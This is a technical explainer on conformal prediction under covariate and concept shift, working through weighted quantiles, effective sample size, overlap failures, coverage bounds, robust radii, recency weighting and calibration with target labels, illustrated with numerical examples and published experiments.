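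*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* shows that the largest weight can overstate the variation. In one of its examples, the quantity that governs the variation is a quarter of its worst-case value. The paper also proves that some of the loss is unavoidable and depends on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared weight over the source, minus 1. This divergence is 2.25 in the two-group example, and dividing 50 by 1 + 2.25 again gives about 15.

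The effective sample size uses only the cases in the batch, so it can be high even when the batch lacks some kinds of input. If all 50 cases came from A, their weights would be equal and n̂ would be 50, although the batch would contain no information about B.

Capping the weights limits how much a single case can affect the threshold. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1% of the target but only 0.001% of the source, giving it a weight of 1,000. If one such case turns up among 100 calibration cases, it has about 91% of the total weight, and its score alone sets the 90% threshold. A cap of 10 would cut its share to about 9%. The cap makes the weights slightly wrong, but by Lei and Candès's bound, this lowers coverage by at most about one percentage point. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* includes the cap in the weight estimation, which also reduces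 overfitting.

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) chooses capped weights directly, to make the source inputs resemble the target inputs on average across a very large set of features. In tests of predicting molecular properties, this reduced the coverage error by more than half compared with existing methods. The paper's bound on that error has one term for the remaining mismatch and another that shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. These terms are useful for understanding the error, but the bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee in small samples, since the second term alone is greater than 1 when the effective sample size is 15.

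### When the prediction set contains everything

The prediction set contains every possible label when the new case's share of the total weight, including its own, is greater than α. For 90% coverage, this happens when w(x) is more than a ninth of the calibration cases' total weight.

In a batch of ten cases, eight from A and two from B, the weights add up to 10. A new case from B has 4/14, or 28.6%, of the total weight, so its 90% interval is the whole line. A new case from A has 0.25/10.25, or 2.4%, and gets a finite interval. Since 80% of the target comes from B, four in five intervals are the whole line and always contain the true value. The procedure could therefore miss half of the cases from A and still reach 90% coverage.

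Thirty-six calibration cases, the rough minimum for predicting a case from B, are often too few. They give a finite interval only if at least eight of them come from B, which happens 43% of the time. With 50 calibration cases, the chance of a finite interval rises to about 90%.

Ying and colleagues studied the same effect in a simulation with one numerical input. The target inputs followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The source inputs had the same standard deviation, but the researchers moved their mean in steps from 0 to 6 to reduce the overlap. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, with batches of 10, 50 and 100 cases. Overall coverage stayed above 90%, but more intervals became infinite as the overlap shrank. Coverage among the finite intervals fell below 90%, and the drop seemed larger for smaller batches.

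This can happen because an infinite interval never misses, so all the misses fall among the finite ones. If at most a fraction α of all cases are misses, the miss rate among finite intervals can be as high as α divided by the probability of a finite interval. Ying and colleagues' bound follows:

coverage among finite intervals ≥ 1 − α / (probability of a finite interval)

If half of the intervals are finite, the coverage guarantee for them is 80%. If only a tenth are finite, they have no guarantee.

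In another simulation, the source had mean −3 and a smaller spread than the target, and each batch had 100 cases. The researchers knew the true ratio.

| Standard deviation of the source | Overall coverage | Finite intervals | Coverage among finite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 41.2% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 73.3% | 88.4% |

The narrower source looks better on overall coverage alone, but it gave a finite interval less than half the time. Coverage among those finite intervals was well above the guaranteed minimum of 75.7%, but still below 90%. Anyone reporting the coverage of a weighted method should therefore also report how many of its intervals were finite.

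One remedy is to collect calibration data from several sources that cover different parts of the target. Ying and colleagues tested this with ten-dimensional inputs, estimated ratios and two to ten sources. When the features were strongly correlated, using one selected source gave finite intervals 53.6% of the time. Pooling all the sources raised this to 92.1%, with 90.6% coverage among the finite intervals. The guarantee for pooled data is slightly weaker because the pooled cases are not independent draws from one distribution. Computing an interval from each source and keeping the shortest is unsafe, as it lowered overall coverage to 86.6% with two sources of standard deviation 2.

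### No overlap

Suppose the target also contains a group C that never occurs under the source. Computing the likelihood ratio for C would require dividing by zero, so the coverage theorem does not apply. Lei and Candès treat such a weight as infinite, so all of the normalized weight falls on the point at infinity and the prediction set is the whole real line. Ying and colleagues do the same for inputs outside the range of every source. They argue that nobody can quantify the uncertainty there without assumptions about the distribution of labels given the inputs.

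If group C makes up 30% of the target, returning the whole line for C and covering 90% of the rest gives 93% coverage overall. Applying the threshold for A and B to C instead could give any coverage in C from 0% to 100%, so overall coverage could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. The calibration data could not narrow that range.

A lack of overlap can go unnoticed when the ratio is estimated. If the user trains the classifier on equally large source and target samples and caps its probabilities at 0.99, no weight can exceed 99. Once the calibration weights add up to 891, a case from C gets a finite interval, even though no calibration case resembles it. A sample also can't prove that overlap is missing. If 1,000 source inputs include none from C, the group may be absent from the source or, at the 95% confidence level, may make up as much as 0.3% of it.

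Laghuvarapu and colleagues also offer a version of their method that makes no prediction for inputs without enough support in the source data. The user sets the minimum fraction of target inputs to keep, and the method jointly selects the inputs and the weights. Its coverage result applies only to the inputs it keeps.

Overlap can fail without any concept shift. Suppose a courier firm that has never delivered further than 30 kilometres accepts a parcel for a town 200 kilometres away. Roads and traffic have not changed, so a trip of that length takes as long as it always did. But the firm has never observed its predictor's error on such a trip, and it cannot learn that error by reweighting its short trips. A good model of driving times might still predict the trip well, but the firm would be relying on that model's assumptions instead of a conformal guarantee. The firm also cannot tell from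 its old deliveries whether long trips take as long as they used to, so it has to assume that only the inputs have changed.

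## Why does the argument fail when labels given inputs change?

In the coverage proof, the weights reduce to w(x) because the label factor equals 1. Under concept shift it no longer does, and the correct weight is the joint likelihood ratio

r(x, y) = w(x) · Q(y | x) / P(y | x)

which depends on the label as well as the input.

The guarantee would still hold if the user knew r and used it in place of w, because the general theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues allows weights that depend on the label. Since the new case has no label yet, the user would try each candidate label y, give the new case the weight r(x, y), compute the threshold, and keep y if its score is no higher than the threshold.

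In the two-group example, scores run evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 3 in group B, and the target is 20% A and 80% B. Suppose that in group B, labels scoring above 2 become twice as likely and labels scoring below 2 become half as likely. The weighted threshold of 2.625 now covers 75% of group B and 80% of the target. The joint ratio corrects this by giving a case from B a weight of 4 × 2 = 8 if its score is above 2 and 4 × ½ = 2 if its score is below 2. This raises the threshold to about 2.81 and coverage to 90%.

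Finding r is difficult because estimating it with a classifier, as for w, would take labelled cases from both the source and the target. Unlabelled target inputs are not enough, because their distribution, Q(x), can be the same for any Q(y | x). Ai and Ren therefore call covariate shift identifiable and the shift in labels given inputs not identifiable. A courier firm can learn from tomorrow's list of addresses which trips will be common, but even a longer list would contain no information about a new speed limit.

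### When weighting helps and when it does harm

Suppose the scores in group B spread out, so that they run evenly from 0 to 6 instead of 0 to 3. The weighted threshold is still 2.625, since it depends only on the calibration scores and the inputs. It covers all of group A but only 2.625/6, or 43.75%, of group B. Coverage under the target is

0.2 + 0.8 · 0.4375 = 0.55

or 55% instead of 90%. The user gets no warning. The estimated weights are correct, the effective sample size is the same as before, and a large calibration batch still gives finite sets.

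Reaching 90% coverage would require a threshold of 5.25, but no calibration score is higher than 3. Although the inputs overlap completely in this example, labels that score above 3 never occurred under the source, so even weighting by the joint ratio could not produce that threshold.

Weighting still improved coverage here, since the unweighted threshold of 1.5 would have covered only 40%. But it can also reduce coverage. Suppose that in the target that is 95% A, the scores in group A widen to run from 0 to 3, as they already do in group B. Weighting lowers the threshold to 0.931, because group A makes up nearly all of the target and had small errors before the change. That threshold covers 0.931/3, or 31%, of the new cases, while the unweighted threshold covers 50%.

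| Target | What changed | Unweighted coverage | Weighted coverage | Threshold needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% A, 80% B | Scores in B widen to 0–6 | 40% | 55% | 5.25 |
| 95% A, 5% B | Scores in A widen to 0–3 | 50% | 31% | 2.7 |

In the second case, the error from the change in inputs partly offsets the error from the change in labels given inputs. Weighting corrects only the first error, so the second remains in full. A user who has reason to suspect concept shift therefore cannot assume that weighting is harmless.

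### How far coverage can fall

The loss has a limit that depends on how much the label distributions differ. The natural measure of this difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Deriving the bound takes three steps.

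1. Imagine an intermediate distribution with the target's inputs and the source's labels, Q(x) · P(y | x). It differs from the source only in its inputs, so the weighted procedure covers at least 1 − α of cases drawn from it.

2. Now hold the calibration data and one new input x constant. The prediction set is then a particular set of labels. Replacing P(y | x) by Q(y | x) can lower the probability that the label falls in this set by at most the total variation distance between the two.

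3. Average over calibration batches and over target inputs:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − E_Q[ TV( P(· | X), Q(· | X) ) ]

In the first example, the distance between the old and new score distributions in group B is ½, because the new distribution puts half of its probability on scores that did not occur before. Group A has not changed, so the average distance over the target is 0.8 · ½ = 0.4. The lower bound on coverage is therefore 50%, and actual coverage is 55%. In the second example, the average distance is 0.95 · ⅔ ≈ 0.63, so the bound is 26.7%, and actual coverage is 31%.

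Both calculations used distances between score distributions, which is valid because coverage depends only on whether the score exceeds the threshold. This can give a much tighter bound than using distances between label distributions. Suppose a courier's predictor was always five minutes too low and is now always five minutes too high. For any given trip, the old and new distributions of delivery times don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1 and the label-based bound is useless. The absolute errors are still five minutes, so coverage is unchanged. Concept shift can even raise coverage if it makes the errors smaller.

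*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows a matching bound for unweighted conformal prediction. Coverage changes by at most the total variation distance between the source and target joint distributions of inputs and labels. This distance is 0.6 in the first example, so the guaranteed minimum coverage is 30% without weights and 50% with them. In the second example both minimums are 26.7%, so a user could not choose between the procedures from the bounds alone, even though weighting reduces actual coverage from 50% to 31%.

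*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains why such bounds can be loose. Total variation measures how much two score distributions differ, but not where they differ. Coverage depends only on how much probability lies below one threshold, so a large difference well above or below it may not affect coverage. The paper instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It splits this distance into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift, and proves that weighting removes the covariate part even when both shifts occur together, which leaves the concept part.

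Xu and colleagues bound the coverage gap by √(2LW), where W is the Wasserstein distance and L is the highest density of the calibration scores. After weighting, W is 1.2 and L is about 0.47 in the first example, so the bound allows a coverage loss of more than 100 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance may be better to minimize when training a predictor, which is how Xu and colleagues use it, but total variation gives a more useful guarantee here.

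Neither bound can reassure a user who has no target labels. The total variation distance depends on Q(y | x), which unlabelled inputs do not determine, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating the distance impractical without access to the densities. The average distance also has no definite value when overlap fails. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the source does not determine P(y | x) at inputs that never occur under it, so any average that includes such inputs is arbitrary.

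One proposed measure pairs target inputs mostly with nearby source inputs and compares the labels across each pair. It is always defined, but it doesn't isolate changes in labels given inputs, because the paired inputs can differ. If the longest trip in a courier's records is 30 kilometres and the new trips are 200 kilometres long, the paired trips will have very different durations. The measure will count this as concept shift even if roads and traffic haven't changed.

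### How large the sets must be without target labels

A more cautious procedure might seem able to give useful sets under any concept shift. Without target labels or further assumptions, none can.

Suppose the labels are ratings from 1 to 10, and a rule for producing prediction sets can use labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs. Suppose also that the rule guarantees 90% coverage on the target distribution, no matter how ratings depend on inputs there.

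The coverage guarantee must hold even if each of the ten ratings is equally likely for every target input. In that case, a set of k ratings contains the true one with probability k/10, so coverage is the average set size divided by 10. For coverage to be at least 90%, the sets must contain at least nine ratings on average.

The rule uses no target labels, so its sets have the same average size whatever the true distribution of ratings. They must therefore contain nine ratings on average even if the ratings are perfectly predictable and nothing about them has changed. In general,

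average set size ≥ (1 − α) · (size of the whole label range)

When labels can be any real number, the same argument applies to random labels over longer and longer ranges, so the prediction set's average length must be infinite.

The trivial rule of leaving out one of the ten ratings at random reaches this limit. It covers exactly 90% of cases under every possible label distribution, without a predictor or any data. No rule with this guarantee can produce smaller sets on average.

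The argument does not use w, so it holds even if the inputs have not shifted and the user knows they have not. Calibrating within groups does not help either, because the missing information is in the target labels, and regrouping the source data does not supply it.

### Two targets that look the same

A user might be willing to rule out completely random ratings as too extreme. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, derive a penalty from only two possible targets. They study classification and require coverage within each true class, so that, for example, the sets for pneumonia patients contain "pneumonia" at least 90% of the time.

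Their construction works as follows, with a hospital and round numbers added for illustration. A hospital has labelled scans from its old machine and unlabelled scans from a new one. One fifth of the new scans are blurred. "Pneumonia" has a higher nonconformity score on every blurred scan than the threshold that would suffice for clear ones. Clear scans that show pneumonia make up a tenth of all the new scans. Two possibilities remain for the blurred scans:

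- None of them shows pneumonia. The threshold for clear scans is then sufficient.
- All of them show pneumonia. Blurred scans are then two thirds of all pneumonia cases, and the threshold has to be higher.

The old labelled scans and the new unlabelled scans are the same under both possibilities. A rule that is valid under the second possibility may miss at most 10% of pneumonia cases. Even if every miss falls on a blurred scan, the rule must include "pneumonia" for at least 1 − 0.1/(2/3) = 85% of the blurred scans. Because the data are the same, the rule does this under the first possibility too, where those inclusions are unnecessary. The average set is then at least 0.2 · 0.85 = 0.17 labels larger than necessary. Choosing the sets at random does not avoid this increase.

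This is much less than nine ratings out of ten, because the rule has to allow for only two targets. The result applies to coverage within each class when the shift is otherwise unrestricted. Han and colleagues stress that it does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a known limit on the joint ratio. Each of these assumptions helps by excluding some of the targets that fit the data. In the hospital, a doctor who knew that blur has nothing to do with illness could dismiss both possibilities. Without such an assumption, they propose labelling a sample of target cases.

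Experiments by Han and colleagues show that a shift can reduce coverage much more for some classes than for others. When they moved a system that recognises human actions from one collection of recordings to another made with different sensors, overall coverage was 50% against a nominal 90%, and the worst class had no coverage. Calibrating each class separately on the old data made almost no difference. In a shift from clip art to real images, overall coverage was 98%, but coverage for the worst class was only 19%. They do not claim to know what kind of shift caused the failure with the new sensors, and a loss of coverage alone is not evidence of concept shift.

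### How often labels given inputs change

The impossibility results allow for every conceivable change in the labels. How much they matter in practice depends on which changes occur, and researchers can study this most easily when they have labels from both distributions.

The most systematic evidence comes from tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained predictors on US census and traffic data from one place or period and tested them on another. To separate covariate shift from concept shift, they gave more weight to inputs common in both the source and the target. A fall in accuracy on these shared inputs points to concept shift, a change in the labels given the inputs. Among 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, concept shift accounted for most of the fall in 87.2%.

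| Prediction task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
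| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

The last row is a useful check because the researchers created that shift themselves by changing the mix of ages within California. The method correctly attributed none of the fall to concept shift.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025) is an enlarged version of the same study, covering eight datasets and 172 pairs of distributions. Concept shift is still the most prevalent kind. It also reports that algorithms designed to be robust to distribution shift performed no better than ordinary ones.

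These figures do not give the share of all shifts that are concept shifts. The 87.2% refers to pairs chosen because accuracy had fallen a lot, which excludes mild shifts of either kind. The studies also measured accuracy, which can fall without any loss of coverage if the calibration errors were already large.

The figures also depend on which features the tables include. Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in such data because important features are missing. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ. If the table described the local economy, some of this concept shift would become covariate shift. Some might also become a lack of overlap, if no Californian county had an economy like Puerto Rico's.

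Pictures and text usually contain most of what a person needs to label them, so Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in such data unless the labels are very noisy. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which studies 7,650 shifts between places, draws the same contrast and attributes it to the consistency of human labels across images. Both papers offer this as an explanation and do not measure it.

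*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) reports a direct test on CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures with labels from many people. The test measures how much knowing the label as well as the input helps to tell which of two samples a case came from. It detected a deliberate corruption of 10% of the labels but no differences between real groups of annotators. The paper presents the null result as a limit on the test's sensitivity, so small differences may still exist. Agreement about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog is also weak evidence about judgements people are more likely to disagree on.

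The clearest case study of coverage loss comes from supply chains. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated classifiers for eight tasks on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on later months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 77.1 percentage points for predicting payment terms but by only 0.1 points for predicting the sales office. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, and their results had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage.

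Lee attributes the worst failures to models' heavy reliance on a single feature rather than to hidden concept shift. Tasks that used transaction numbers did especially badly because those numbers hardly ever recurred in the test data. This lack of overlap can be as damaging as concept shift, and tests that detect a change in the inputs do not measure how much a predictor depends on the part that changed.

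In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses from psychology and related fields. They used the result at one site to construct a 95% prediction interval for the result at another. Coverage fell below 95% for intervals that ignored the differences between sites, and also for intervals that adjusted for participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political views. The adjustment sometimes lowered coverage, because the adjusted intervals underestimated the remaining uncertainty. These were not conformal intervals, but they show that correcting for the inputs can reduce coverage in real data.

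Jin and colleagues then compared the sizes of the two shifts. They measured covariate shift by how far the average characteristics of participants differed between sites, relative to their normal spread. They measured concept shift by the part of the change in the result that these characteristics did not explain, again relative to its spread. On these scales, concept shift was present but usually no larger than covariate shift. Without the scaling, this pattern did not appear reliably. Intervals that assumed this limit had valid coverage and were much shorter than intervals designed for the worst case.

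If the pattern were general, a user could estimate the likely size of the hidden shift from the visible one. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random differences affect observed and unobserved characteristics alike. The model suits laboratories that are all trying to run the same experiment. Jin and colleagues warn that it may not suit a deliberate change, such as recruiting students for one study and only middle-aged people for the next.

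## Which guarantees remain available under concept shift?

Unless the user has target labels and can measure how they changed, any useful guarantee under concept shift needs an assumption that rules out some of the ways the labels could have changed, such as the limit Jin and colleagues placed on the hidden shift.

### A limit on how much the labels change

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues proposed robust conformal prediction in *Robust Validation* (2020). The user picks a radius, the largest distance between the source and target distributions at which the prediction sets should keep their coverage. The method calculates how far coverage could fall for the worst target distribution within that radius and raises the quantile level to compensate.

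A radius that bounds the shift in inputs and labels together has to be large whenever the inputs change a lot. Ai and Ren instead correct for the change in inputs with the likelihood ratio w and use the radius only to bound the change in the distribution of labels given inputs. This bound must hold at every input.

One way to measure the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome has become. It is 0 for identical distributions and infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to outcomes that were impossible before. For a radius ρ and 90% coverage, the method works as follows:

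1. Suppose the weighted sets would cover a fraction β of target cases if labels given inputs had not changed.
2. Let z be the coverage after the change. Consider only whether the set contains the label. Reducing many labels to these two outcomes cannot increase the divergence, so z must satisfy

   z · ln(z/β) + (1 − z) · ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ

3. The smallest such z is the worst-case coverage. Choose β so that this is 90%, and run the weighted procedure at level β.

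The argument holds even though coverage varies across inputs and calibration batches. Worst-case coverage is a convex function of β, so its average is at least as high as its value at the average β.

A KL radius of 0.1 raises the level to about 98.3%, since 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.9834) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.0166) ≈ 0.1. If distance is measured by total variation instead, coverage can fall by at most the radius r, so the level is 90% plus r.

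| Radius | Level with KL | Calibration cases for a finite set | Level with total variation | Calibration cases for a finite set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 93.7% | 15 | 91% | 11 |
| 0.05 | 96.9% | 31 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 60 | 100% | No number is enough |

The case counts assume equal weights. Once r reaches 10%, the level is 100% and every interval is infinite. A total variation radius of 10% allows a tenth of the probability to move to labels that never occurred before, and we cannot tell from old scores how large a threshold those labels need. A finite KL radius excludes such labels.

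The choice of distance can therefore matter as much as the radius. The earlier change made labels scoring above 2 in group B twice as likely and the others half as likely, so 90% coverage required a threshold of about 2.81. Its KL divergence is about 0.23. A user who allowed for exactly that divergence would raise the level to 99.6% and get a threshold of about 2.985, which covers 99% of the target. The total variation distance is one third, and a user who allowed for that would get only infinite intervals.

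If the scores in group B spread to twice their old range, the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is one half, so neither version can give a finite interval.

Ai and Ren tested their method in a simulation with 50 inputs and 1,000 calibration cases. They changed the labels so that the noise exceeded 1.86 standard deviations in 10% of cases instead of 6.3%, a KL divergence of 0.01. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both covered less than the intended 90%. Their method covered almost exactly 90% when the radius was 0.01 and stayed fairly close to 90% at radii up to 0.025. For an accurate predictor, the simulated change is the worst possible within a radius of 0.01, so coverage was not much higher than 90%.

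The method of Cauchois and colleagues was far too conservative in the same simulation and often returned infinite intervals. The largest covariate shift alone had a KL divergence of 0.64. A radius of 0.65 for the joint shift raises the calibration quantile level to about 99.994%, and a finite interval at that level requires about 17,000 calibration cases.

Ai and Ren also used three real datasets, with a target coverage of 80%. One task was to predict whether people in South Dakota earn more than $50,000, using data from New York. Another was to predict how willing people were to share COVID-related headlines, using an earlier study with different participants. The third used student records with simulated outcomes, and the researchers created concept shift by hiding two features. In all three, ordinary and weighted sets covered too little, jointly robust sets covered too much, and the new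 method came close to 80% over a wide range of radii. For the income and headline data, these radii ran from 0.005 to 0.04, which raises the level to between 84% and 90%. The results support the method for mild concept shift.

Unlabelled data cannot show what the radius should be. Ai and Ren suggest using knowledge of the application or estimating an upper limit from a few labelled target cases. If neither is possible, they suggest computing the sets for several radii. This shows how the sets grow as the user allows for more change, but not how much change has occurred. If the chosen radius is too small, the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

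### Recent cases and gradual drift

When labels keep arriving and the distribution changes slowly, the newest cases are the most relevant. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, based on how closely the user expects it to resemble the new case. The new case gets a weight of 1. As under covariate shift, the method then takes a weighted quantile of the calibration scores, with the new case's share of the weight placed at infinity.

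These weights differ from the likelihood ratio because the user fixes them in advance, without looking at the data. They don't have to match the actual shift. If cases are independent, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 · Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(case i, new case)

where w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight on case i. The amount subtracted limits what Barber and colleagues call the coverage gap. Each distance is between joint distributions of inputs and labels, so the bound applies to concept shift as well as covariate shift. They also prove a sharper version that compares nonconformity scores, which ignores changes that do not affect the predictor's errors. If the cases are exchangeable after all, the gap is zero, so using fixed weights costs no coverage.

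Suppose the new case has weight 1 and each earlier case has ρ times the weight of the next newer one, where ρ is the decay rate. If the distribution moves by at most ε per time step in total variation, the coverage gap is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is two percentage points. If the drift is five times as fast, the bound is ten percentage points.

Forgetting old cases faster reduces this bound but leaves less data. With ρ = 0.99, the weights of a long record of old cases add up to about 99, so the new case has about 1% of the total weight. With ρ = 0.9, they always add up to less than 9, so the new case has more than 10% of the total weight and every 90% interval is infinite, however long the record is.

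After a sudden change, the gap is at most ρᵏ, where k is the number of labelled cases since the change. With ρ = 0.99, the bound falls to five percentage points after about 300 such cases.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with pure concept shift, where the inputs kept the same distribution but their relation to the label changed. They also used it to predict how much electricity flowed between two Australian states over two and a half years. The table gives average coverage at a nominal 90%, with average interval width in brackets. In the last column, the predictor also gave more weight to recent cases.

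| Data | Equal weights | Recent cases weighted | Predictor weighted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two sudden changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulation, steady drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |
| Electricity, shuffled in time | 89.9% (0.639) | 90.8% (0.652) | 90.8% (0.663) |

Shuffling the data removed both the drift and the loss of coverage. Weighting the calibration cases restored most of the coverage but widened the intervals. Updating the predictor as well made the intervals narrower than the original ones on all the drifting data, because the predictions improved. But the method requires some labelled cases that resemble the new one.

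### Using the classifier's own predictions as labels

A known link between source and target can partly replace target labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers whose inputs change in appearance, for example because a camera has become noisier. They make three assumptions:

- Each class is as common in the target as in the source.
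- Within each class, inputs move by no more than a fixed distance.
- A small movement of the input changes the classifier's margin only a little. The margin is the amount by which the true class outscores its best rival.

These assumptions allow the distribution of labels given inputs to change. For example, if blurred sevens start to look like ones, an image that looks like a one may become more likely to be a seven.

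Pseudo-calibration labels the unlabelled target inputs with the classifier's own predictions and calibrates on the result. At a nominal level of 1 − α, coverage is at least

1 − α − (the classifier's loss on the source) − (the largest effect of the movement on the margin)

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and between 0 and 1 for a narrowly correct one. With a nominal level of 80%, a loss of 0.1 and a movement effect of 0.05, the guarantee is 65%.

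In the simplest version, the predicted label always has the lowest score, so any finite threshold is too low to admit a second label. Coverage then cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the predicted label with a random one wherever the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold and never lowers coverage. They use labelled source data to set the cut-off for uncertainty.

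They tested both versions on images with added noise and a changed appearance. The nominal level was 80%, and the figures in brackets are the average number of labels per set.

| Images | Old labels | Predicted labels | Some random labels | True target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, strong noise | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |
| 10 kinds of object, strong noise | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
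| 100 kinds of object, mild noise | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |

The random labels helped in every row, but the results ranged from far too little coverage to sets almost three times as large as necessary. Without target labels, a user could not tell whether coverage was too low or the sets were too large. The noise also did not change any image's true label, so the experiments provide no evidence about cases in which people apply a different standard to the same input.

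### Labels from the target

The most direct remedy is to label some target cases and calibrate on them. These cases are exchangeable with future target cases, so the ordinary guarantee holds whatever has changed, and the user can keep the old predictor. In the example where group B's scores spread to twice their old range, a large labelled target sample would give a threshold close to the required 5.25. However, labelling takes work, and the guarantee lasts only until the target distribution changes again.

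Nine target labels are enough for a finite 90% interval, but that guarantee averages over calibration batches. To be 95% confident that the interval from a particular batch has at least 90% coverage, a user needs at least 29 labels. The largest of m independent scores falls below the true 90% threshold with probability 0.9ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 29. With fewer labels, even using the largest observed score as the threshold doesn't give 95% confidence.

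Han and colleagues extend this calculation to classifiers that must reach the desired coverage within every class. Their target audit collects labelled target cases from each of K classes and sets a separate threshold for each. To have confidence 1 − δ in all the thresholds together, it allows each one a failure probability of δ/(2K). A finite threshold for 90% coverage then requires

0.9ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K)

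With 95% confidence, this comes to 74 labels per class for 60 classes (4,440 in total) and 91 per class for 345 classes (31,395 in total). The number per class grows slowly with the number of classes, but the total grows at least in proportion to it.

These are minimums for a finite threshold, and that threshold may still be much too high. In a test on recognising 60 human actions, Han and colleagues compared the audit with ordinary calibration of each class on the same target labels. The audit's sets were 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class, and still 2.25 times as large with 149. Getting close to the best threshold takes more labels, because halving the permitted error requires about four times as many.

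Rare classes increase the number of labels needed if the user cannot choose which classes to label. In a simulation with 345 classes, the most common of which was ten times as common as the rarest, an average of 59% of the thresholds were still infinite after 31,395 randomly chosen target cases were labeled.

When only average coverage matters, a few hundred labels can also show where the old classifier has become unreliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) splits the labelled target cases into two parts. It uses the first to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old classifier is right about a given input, and the second for calibration.

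Suppose the old classifier is 99% sure that a tissue image shows a tumour, but the audit model estimates a 60% chance that the classifier is right about images of this kind. The method replaces 99% and 1% with 60% and 40%, then applies conformal prediction as usual, so the prediction set is more likely to contain both answers. Average coverage does not depend on the quality of the audit model, because the calibration cases still come from the target distribution. A second version groups inputs by the audit model's output and guarantees coverage within each group.

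Zhou and colleagues tested this with between 200 and 5,000 target labels. In one experiment, the classifier was trained on tissue images from one hospital, and 10% of the target images came from another. Ordinary recalibration on target labels reached 90% coverage on average but covered too few of the images on which the classifier was unreliable. Retraining the classifier gave unnecessarily large prediction sets. The audited versions covered the difficult images better while keeping the average set small. However, most of the target data in these tests still resembled the source data. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a good audit model is hard to train with very few labels, especially since calibration needs some of them.

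### Correcting the level after each label

These uses of target labels all assume that the target distribution stays the same between calibration and use. Gibbs and Candès (2021) drop this assumption in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, where the user learns the true label after each prediction. Their method widens the next prediction set if the current one misses the true label and narrows it slightly otherwise.

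Let αₜ be the miss rate that the user feeds into the conformal procedure at time t, starting at α. After each label arrives, the user applies the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and the authors' choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore offset one miss, and αₜ stays level only when one prediction in ten fails.

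The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If αₜ drops below 0, the next set contains everything, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the next set is empty, so it must miss and αₜ falls. It can therefore never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Since αₜ records the running difference between intended and actual misses, that difference must stay bounded too. After T predictions, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

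(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT)

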